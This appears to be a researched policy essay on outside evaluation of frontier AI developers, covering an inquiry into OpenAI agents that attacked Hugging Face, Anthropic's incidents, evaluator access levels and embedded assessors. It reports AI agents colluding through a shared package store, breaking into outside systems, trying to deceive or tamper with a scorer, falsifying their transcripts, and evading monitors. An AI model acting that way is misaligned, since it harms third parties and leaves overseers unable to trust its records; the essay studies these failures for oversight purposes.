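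The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was useful for reconstructing the attack but could easily have missed agents that behaved differently. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

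The investigators then checked whether the set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This check was much better than accepting OpenAI's word that the transcripts were representative, but it was not fully independent, because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

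#### What they found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve secret data called a flag. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used the resulting message board, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

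Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. They reasoned, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining a flag improperly. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

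OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators' account suggests that securing the solutions would not have removed the motive, because the agents could already generate flags and were looking for a way to make them look legitimate. This illustrates what an outside inquiry can add, even when the company limits it to a narrow set of questions.

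The investigators also found that agents had altered the records an investigator would rely on. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, because successful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript.

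#### Using AI agents to investigate AI agents

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, far more than three people could check in the time they had. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expected that they had missed others.

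GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, the investigators had to consider whether it might mislead them on purpose. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected one.

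This weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could check the rough number of agents and messages against the records. Their account of why the agents acted as they did depends more on how the analysis agents selected and summarised passages. Without AI, though, the investigators could not have done a similar inquiry in the time they had. More time would have let them read more of the transcripts themselves, and using models from another developer might have reduced the risk of collusion.

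#### Redactions and criticism

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

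They also acknowledged a pressure similar to the one METR had described in the Frontier Risk Report. They worried that their conduct might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

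Mother Jones criticised the six-day limit and the reliance on AI agents, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". The investigators themselves described their inquiry as brief and their answers as preliminary. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent and at its discretion. More days at OpenAI would not solve that problem. The experts called for a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and could bring in outside experts such as METR.

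Their criticism is persuasive because the most important omissions came from limits on the inquiry's scope. OpenAI could refuse to let outsiders examine its training, its safeguards or the later attacks on its own systems, and the investigators could not compel it to. The argument for the voluntary inquiry is that it produced a detailed public account six weeks after the attack ended. The same experts say that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate.

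### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic agreed to a longer inquiry. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that a faulty set-up had connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said the company was planning an independent review with METR. On 9 September Anthropic announced that the two had signed an agreement, and disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

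Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for the first disclosure. It found the records in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for the review therefore improved the public record before METR's investigation had produced any findings. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

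The company had also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their chains of thought that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

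Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning its models from points in the original transcripts. The internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, which looks reassuring in the transcript, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, kept taking offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The Hugging Face investigators could not run such experiments on the research model behind most of that attack because they did not have access to it.

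METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents. It gives METR broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

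These terms are closer to METR's July proposal than OpenAI's were. The wider range of transcripts should help METR judge whether the incidents belong to a pattern, which the Hugging Face investigators could not address. Another obvious question for METR is what caused the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, since Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. Anthropic had studied the January incident less deeply than the others.

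Eight weeks from the announcement was early November. METR published a report on the pace of Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express notes that this was separate from the incident investigation. As of 23 November, the list of updates on METR's website included no report on the four incidents, though the list is incomplete and also omits the Hugging Face report. Until METR publishes its findings, the public has mainly Anthropic's own account of why its models acted as they did.

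## Access to models, information and time

An evaluator can have plenty of one kind of access and very little of another. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI, but they could not run the main model involved. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has.

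More access of any kind can help an evaluator avoid missing a dangerous ability or reporting one the model lacks. It also increases the developer's risk of leaks and takes some staff time, since employees have to set up the access, prepare documents and oversee the work.

### Access to the model

Black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can include a model's answers, its raw chain of thought, "helpful-only" versions that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. By this definition, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

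These additions are useful because a refusal can hide an ability. A helpful-only version shows what someone might get from the model after defeating its safeguards, and the chain of thought can help show whether the model was unable to do a task or held back. The risk to the developer is fairly low because the weights stay on its servers, although a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. The main weakness of black-box testing is that it depends on finding the right request. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and these methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

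Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. An evaluator may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. But an evaluator can also use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. If the data or methods used to get around the model's safeguards leaked, they could help someone misuse it.

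White-box access lets an evaluator see and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the result, and retrain the model towards any chosen goal. The evaluator can then look for internal signs of lying, or alter the model's internal state to bring out a hidden ability. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, because someone with it might reconstruct parts of the model.

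Most of the evidence that white-box methods find more than black-box ones comes from models with public weights. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models. OpenAI's November agreement with the interpretability company Goodfire may change that.

### What repeated trials can rule out

A clean black-box result may establish little. If an evaluator runs a model *n* times and never sees a certain behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This assumes that the trials are independent, so a behaviour that occurs at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never appearing. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%.

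After 100 clean trials, the behaviour could still occur up to about 3% of the time, and after 3,000, up to about 0.1%. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 uses, 100 trials have about a 10% chance of detecting it, while 3,000 trials have about a 95% chance.

If people use the model ten million times, a rate of 3% would mean 300,000 occurrences, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out the higher figures. The evaluator would need about 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one expected occurrence in ten million uses. That might be possible for short questions, but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

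All of this assumes that the trials contain the same mix of requests, tools and circumstances that the model will meet in use, and that the evaluator recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. An evaluator who runs one prompt 3,000 times learns mostly about that prompt. If the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better because of it, even millions of trials would not give a bound on its behaviour in use. Evaluators can partly compensate by choosing situations more likely than ordinary ones to produce the behaviour, but then they no longer have a direct estimate of how often it will occur in use.

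Access to log-probabilities can reduce the number of trials an evaluator needs. If a model has to answer yes or no and gives "yes" a probability of 0.1%, the evaluator can read that from a single query instead of sampling repeatedly until a rare "yes" appears. This helps less with a long agent task, where the outcome may depend on hundreds of steps.

### Measuring the value of deeper access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an evaluator gains by looking inside a model. They trained small neural networks called probes to detect lies by four language models with public weights. They varied how much access each probe had to the model's internals, the size of the probe, and the number of training transcripts, from 100 to 3,000. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply,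 so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Most of the benefit came from the layer of activations nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data made up for much of the missing access, but not quite all. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 for probes with one layer and 100 transcripts. Probes with one layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

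The best use of an evaluator's resources depended on the question. Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Probes given only the model's final answer did no better than chance, regardless of their size or the amount of data. But extra queries and larger probes helped much more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, because the outputs already contained the necessary information. Both experiments used small classifiers, which are far simpler than frontier models.

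With full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on one of the new kinds. The training examples were lies that the models had been told to tell. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a detector trained this way would work on a frontier model that deceives people on its own initiative, even if they have complete access to the model.

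### Information about the model

Evaluators need some information from the developer's files. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into four groups: training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards.

Information about training data helps an evaluator predict what the model may have learned. A developer could name only the topics it excluded, estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let the evaluator query the data. Fuller disclosure reveals more of the developer's methods for selecting data, which competitors could copy.

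Deployment details include the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, and the tools the model can use. These details can help an evaluator tell whether a model that declines a dangerous request is unable to carry it out or is following an instruction. The software around a model can also change its performance considerably, so an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer builds its agents may underestimate them. But the developer may not want outsiders to learn how it gets the best results from its models.

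A developer can give an evaluator a bare assurance about its own test results, describe its methods, or share complete reports with transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance takes little staff time and reveals almost nothing, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. Transcripts would help an evaluator see whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a badly run test, but they may contain hazardous information, for example about pathogens, so the developer has to control who can read them.

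Information about safeguards helps an evaluator find weaknesses. For example, if a developer shares the error rates and thresholds of its filters, the evaluator can aim tests at the requests most likely to get through. An attacker who obtained this information could target the same requests.

### Time

Evaluators have often had much less time than the EU Code of Practice recommends. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 ran for ten business days, half the Code's figure.

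In a week or so, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic attacks. They usually can't design a new test, adapt their software to an unfamiliar model or rerun tests that failed. A clean result from a short evaluation may therefore mean only that the model has no obvious problem. With more time, evaluators can work harder at elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and repeat tests often enough to measure uncertainty.

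A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the evaluator could end up assessing a version that nobody will use, as partly happened with GPT-4 in 2023. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would help, but the developer would have to leave time for that too.

More access to models, information or time can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. For instance, log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the three can generally replace one another. Evaluators with only a week will not read thousands of pages of documents, and even complete documentation may not help them find a backdoor if they can only query the model.

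### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with raw chain of thought, helpful-only versions and control of filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training goals and direct access to filters |
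| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and more deployment settings | Adds a breakdown of training data, full test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
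| Authors' match to the Code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" |

The Code, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely. The last row of the table is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and the Code does not contain these levels. They acknowledge that others could reasonably read the Code differently, and that following "best practice" or "the state of the art" might not be enough to comply.

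The mapping also does not fully match some of the paper's own evidence. The paper describes AL1 as current best practice, but AL1 includes 20 business days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. AL1 is therefore partly a recommendation, at least in the amount of time it gives evaluators.

AL2 also omits observing activations, which Charnock and colleagues list as a form of grey-box access, even though AL2 is meant to be the grey-box level. A developer could provide everything in AL2 and still withhold the kind of access that most improved lie detection in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. Adding at least a limited view of activations would make sense. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 as it stands.

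### Levels of assurance

Outsiders need to know more than what an evaluator had access to in order to judge how far they can trust its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors gather more evidence, cover more of the company and assume less about its honesty.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one system over a few weeks or months. Auditors query several versions of the model, review some internal documents and interview key staff. They largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious inconsistencies between policies and documents, but they will miss anything the company hides.

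An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes at least several months and also covers the company's wider practices. Auditors have grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, and records of decisions and past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they are examining is the one the company has deployed. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. Auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

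At AAL-3, or high assurance, auditors work with the company for years and may examine any system or decision. They have white-box access to all its models and continuously monitor how it uses its computing power. They should be able to detect most concealment, including an undisclosed major training run. They assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

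AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several teams check the evidence separately, inspect sites without warning and test hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control, and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

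In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

Brundage and colleagues did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet, mainly because auditors have no reliable way to confirm that they have seen everything. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or a company could train a model that it never mentions. Tracking what all the company's chips are doing would limit the possible size of a hidden project, but is technically difficult. Auditors would also need automatic warnings of important changes, since a company can disable a safeguard almost instantly. And the evidence most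 likely to convince a sceptic is often too sensitive to share. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The assurance levels don't correspond neatly to the access levels. White-box access to one model would satisfy much of AL3 but provide little assurance about a company using a stronger model internally. No number of transcripts would have let the Hugging Face investigators assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope.

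Evaluators also need some control over the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 international test of AI agents in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. An institute in that position contributes expertise but may be unable to repeat the test or check the result itself. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations asks for freedom over scope and methods as well as access, time and computing power.

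### Giving deep access safely

Developers have good reasons to be careful with deep access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report, lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation has ended. Its remedies include giving evaluators only the access they need and setting a time limit. But evaluators often don't know in advance what they will need, so strict limits could stop them from following up an unexpected finding.

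One solution is a controlled interface, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the evaluator request particular operations, such as fine-tuning the model or reading some of its activations. The evaluator can use only the methods that the interface supports, and the results may still reveal something about the model's design. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that runs on secure hardware and limits how much information can leave.

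A developer can also invite evaluators to its offices to read documents or use monitored computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that physical controls can make it safe to share material too sensitive to send elsewhere. But visitors may come across unrelated secrets, and employees have to spend time supervising them. In the first on-site assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

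Companies considering a merger often restrict the most sensitive files to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, with background checks and different auditors handling different secrets. AI companies could start doing this now, but it would be hard to vet many auditors so intensively. Dividing the evidence also makes it harder for any one person to notice how two problems that seem minor combine.

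#### Secure enclaves

Secure computing could let an evaluator test a developer's model without either seeing the other's secrets. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They ran a second test with private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. Google could not see the questions, which it might otherwise have used in training, even by accident, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

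Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip produces a signed record of the software inside, and each side checks this record against the software it expects before sending anything. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. If one side needs to hide part of its code, the system restricts that part to a list of functions that cannot send data out. At the end the evaluator receives overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

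The two sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude against them. In this pilot Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators relied more on the chip manufacturer than they would have with an unrelated cloud provider. Evaluators also need a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses.

The pilot is still a considerable improvement on a 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK institute, which ran GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, on five rows of biology data. OpenMined, which helped build both systems, has also worked with the research group EleutherAI on training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* demonstrated how an evaluator could query a private dataset without access to the sensitive data.

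*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure methods that are possible and those developers use. The Gemini pilot narrowed that gap for tests that put questions to a model and score the answers. Evaluators who want to study a frontier model's activations, or retrain it to look for hidden abilities, will need an enclave that supports much more than such tests.

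## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. As well as running tests, the evaluator can look through training records, see what the monitoring flags from day to day, and ask researchers why they chose one safeguard over another. They may come across a problem that nobody at the company thought to report. An evaluator limited to tests in a secure enclave can answer only the questions they thought of in advance.

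Embedding also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company, because the evaluator needs the company's computers, its employees' goodwill and its permission to stay. The terms of the placement affect what the evaluator can contribute, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced very different terms in autumn 2026.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. The essay appeared two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, also supported the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose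 des limites*.

Amodei had asked for more in an earlier essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted qualified third parties to carry out mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's role, since aircraft have to pass technical inspections before they fly.

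The two proposals are compatible. The main attraction of the September plan is that companies can embed evaluators without waiting for a law. The experience might also help legislators write a better law. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also withdraw their access.

The pledges left most of the terms open. Reuters reported in October, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. According to the same story, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

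### METR's team at Anthropic

The six METR employees at Anthropic have company computers, office space and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access", and the company says it roughly matches the access its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

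Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. So it shows METR the evidence, and METR publishes its conclusions and reasons. Anthropic also says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

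#### What METR cannot see

Anthropic withholds a few categories of information from METR, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details partly because METR also works with its competitors, which creates some risk of an accidental leak. Anthropic also considers architecture especially sensitive and usually of little relevance to risk. Where it is highly relevant, Anthropic says it will share the information after explicit internal approval.

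That seems reasonable for most questions, but there are important exceptions. Suppose Anthropic changed a model's design so that it did more of its reasoning internally and wrote less of it down. The change could make the model much harder to monitor, and METR would need to know about it. Anthropic's exception would allow for this, but METR might not know there was anything to ask about.

Anthropic also requires METR to separate the six from the rest of its staff. They work under an enforceable contract, and their METR colleagues are kept out of the team's work, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes METR less able to combine what it learns at different companies. For example, an evaluator who knew that one company's monitor had missed a trick might want to try it on another's.

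#### What METR can publish

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions, but only of information in narrow, predefined categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

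Anthropic has the final say on whether information belongs in one of the categories. If it stretched a category to cover an embarrassing finding, the public would have to learn of this from METR. METR can also state what access and information it received, which should discourage Anthropic from quietly narrowing the arrangement.

Outsiders have not yet seen how well these limits work, because the terms for METR's October and November publications on Anthropic let the company redact more.

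The October review shows how internal evidence can change an assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It did not think the methods in Anthropic's risk report would reliably have detected a high risk.

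METR had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded. These examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of AI sabotaging safety research higher, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

The review also criticised a benchmark that Anthropic used to judge whether its models could evade monitoring. According to 春夏冬, METR pointed out that the benchmark missed some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and that models had since used such tactics in real incidents. METR wanted someone to attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps. A team with access to the system could do that, but a reviewer with only a report has to infer how well the monitoring works from the examples Anthropic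 included.

#### Three tiers of evaluator

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a system that Anthropic is building.

| Tier | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation, as chosen by Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More than tier 1 | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require certain redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute |
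| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar rights to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in tier 1. In July it published a pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. Reportedly, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. It also accepted Anthropic's view that the risk from novel weapons was low but considerably more uncertain.

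A tier 1 review can therefore be fairly detailed. But Anthropic could have blocked SecureBio's review, so the public can't assume that it would have seen an unfavourable one. SecureBio is now reviewing the corresponding chapter of the August report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights.

Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which it pays directly, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It eventually wants several tier 3 evaluators, each publishing its own analysis. Having several teams with the same access would be an improvement, because readers could see where the teams disagreed and wouldn't have to rely on the judgement of six people.

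### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners may notice dangerous risk-taking before it threatens the public. AI companies also know more about their own risks than outsiders do, and their models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional inspections to keep up.

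The comparison fails because bank examiners have legal powers that evaluators inside AI companies lack. The law requires a bank to admit examiners, even those it expects to be difficult, and to give them the records they ask for. If they find a serious problem, the banking supervisor can order the bank to fix it and impose penalties if it refuses.

METR has a team at Anthropic because the company invited it and signed a contract. Anthropic helped to set the terms, including which information to exclude. If the team concluded that Anthropic was about to deploy a dangerous model internally, it could tell the company and publish a warning, but it could not order Anthropic to stop.

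This also makes redactions more important than they are in banking. Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, but the public can rely to some extent on a supervisor who has read the full report and can act on it. METR's influence comes mainly from publishing its findings. If Anthropic removes part of METR's evidence from a public report, there may be no authority that can both see the missing part and act on it.

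Tom's Hardware reports that some critics see a risk of conflicts of interest like those in accounting and think only state regulation would be adequate. METR's refusal to take payment from AI companies addresses part of this concern, because it has no fee to lose if it displeases them, as an accountant would. But METR could still lose its access, and its staff may find it harder to criticise people they work beside every day. Anthropic says it is admitting evaluators voluntarily and that every frontier developer should do the same, but a company with something serious to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

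### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said public reports from independent assessors could give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk, and that the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may be given saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

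Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have an agreement with its own task and terms. OpenAI also has common protocols for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

#### Apollo Research

Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo will test four claims:

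1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. For the training report, OpenAI will give Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and records of changes to training. Apollo will also be able to consult researchers and will have the computing power to run its own tests.

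Apollo Research has evidence that training can create incentives a developer did not want. It says its earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over users' instructions as they go through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at a task. A model that has learned to do this might have a reason to deceive the grader, though favouring the grader is not itself subversion. The joint work also showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave.

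The claim about internal use depends heavily on whether subversive reasoning is detectable. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring and Apollo's searches together have an independent one-in-five chance of catching each attempt. If models had made three attempts, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three went unnoticed. Apollo therefore has to work out how good the detection is before it can conclude much from finding no attempts, so it makes sense that one report will cover both detectability and internal use.

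#### Apollo's rule on information from employees

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a case for such a rule. An employee might be mistaken, or might be speculating about a system that someone else runs. Formal confirmation would give readers better evidence than an anonymous remark, and employees may speak more freely if they don't expect their remarks to appear in a public report.

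The rule works badly when the employee is right and the company would rather not confirm it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain kind of monitoring alert. Apollo might be able to check this in the alert records, if OpenAI provides them. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

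OpenAI also controls whom Apollo talks to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern privately. METR had asked for private staff interviews a month earlier, in its October proposal.

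Apollo's other reporting rights are stronger. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot.

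#### METR

OpenAI plans two assessments with METR. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample saved models, transcripts from training and testing, and OpenAI's misalignment-monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and can adapt its searches and experiments as it learns more.

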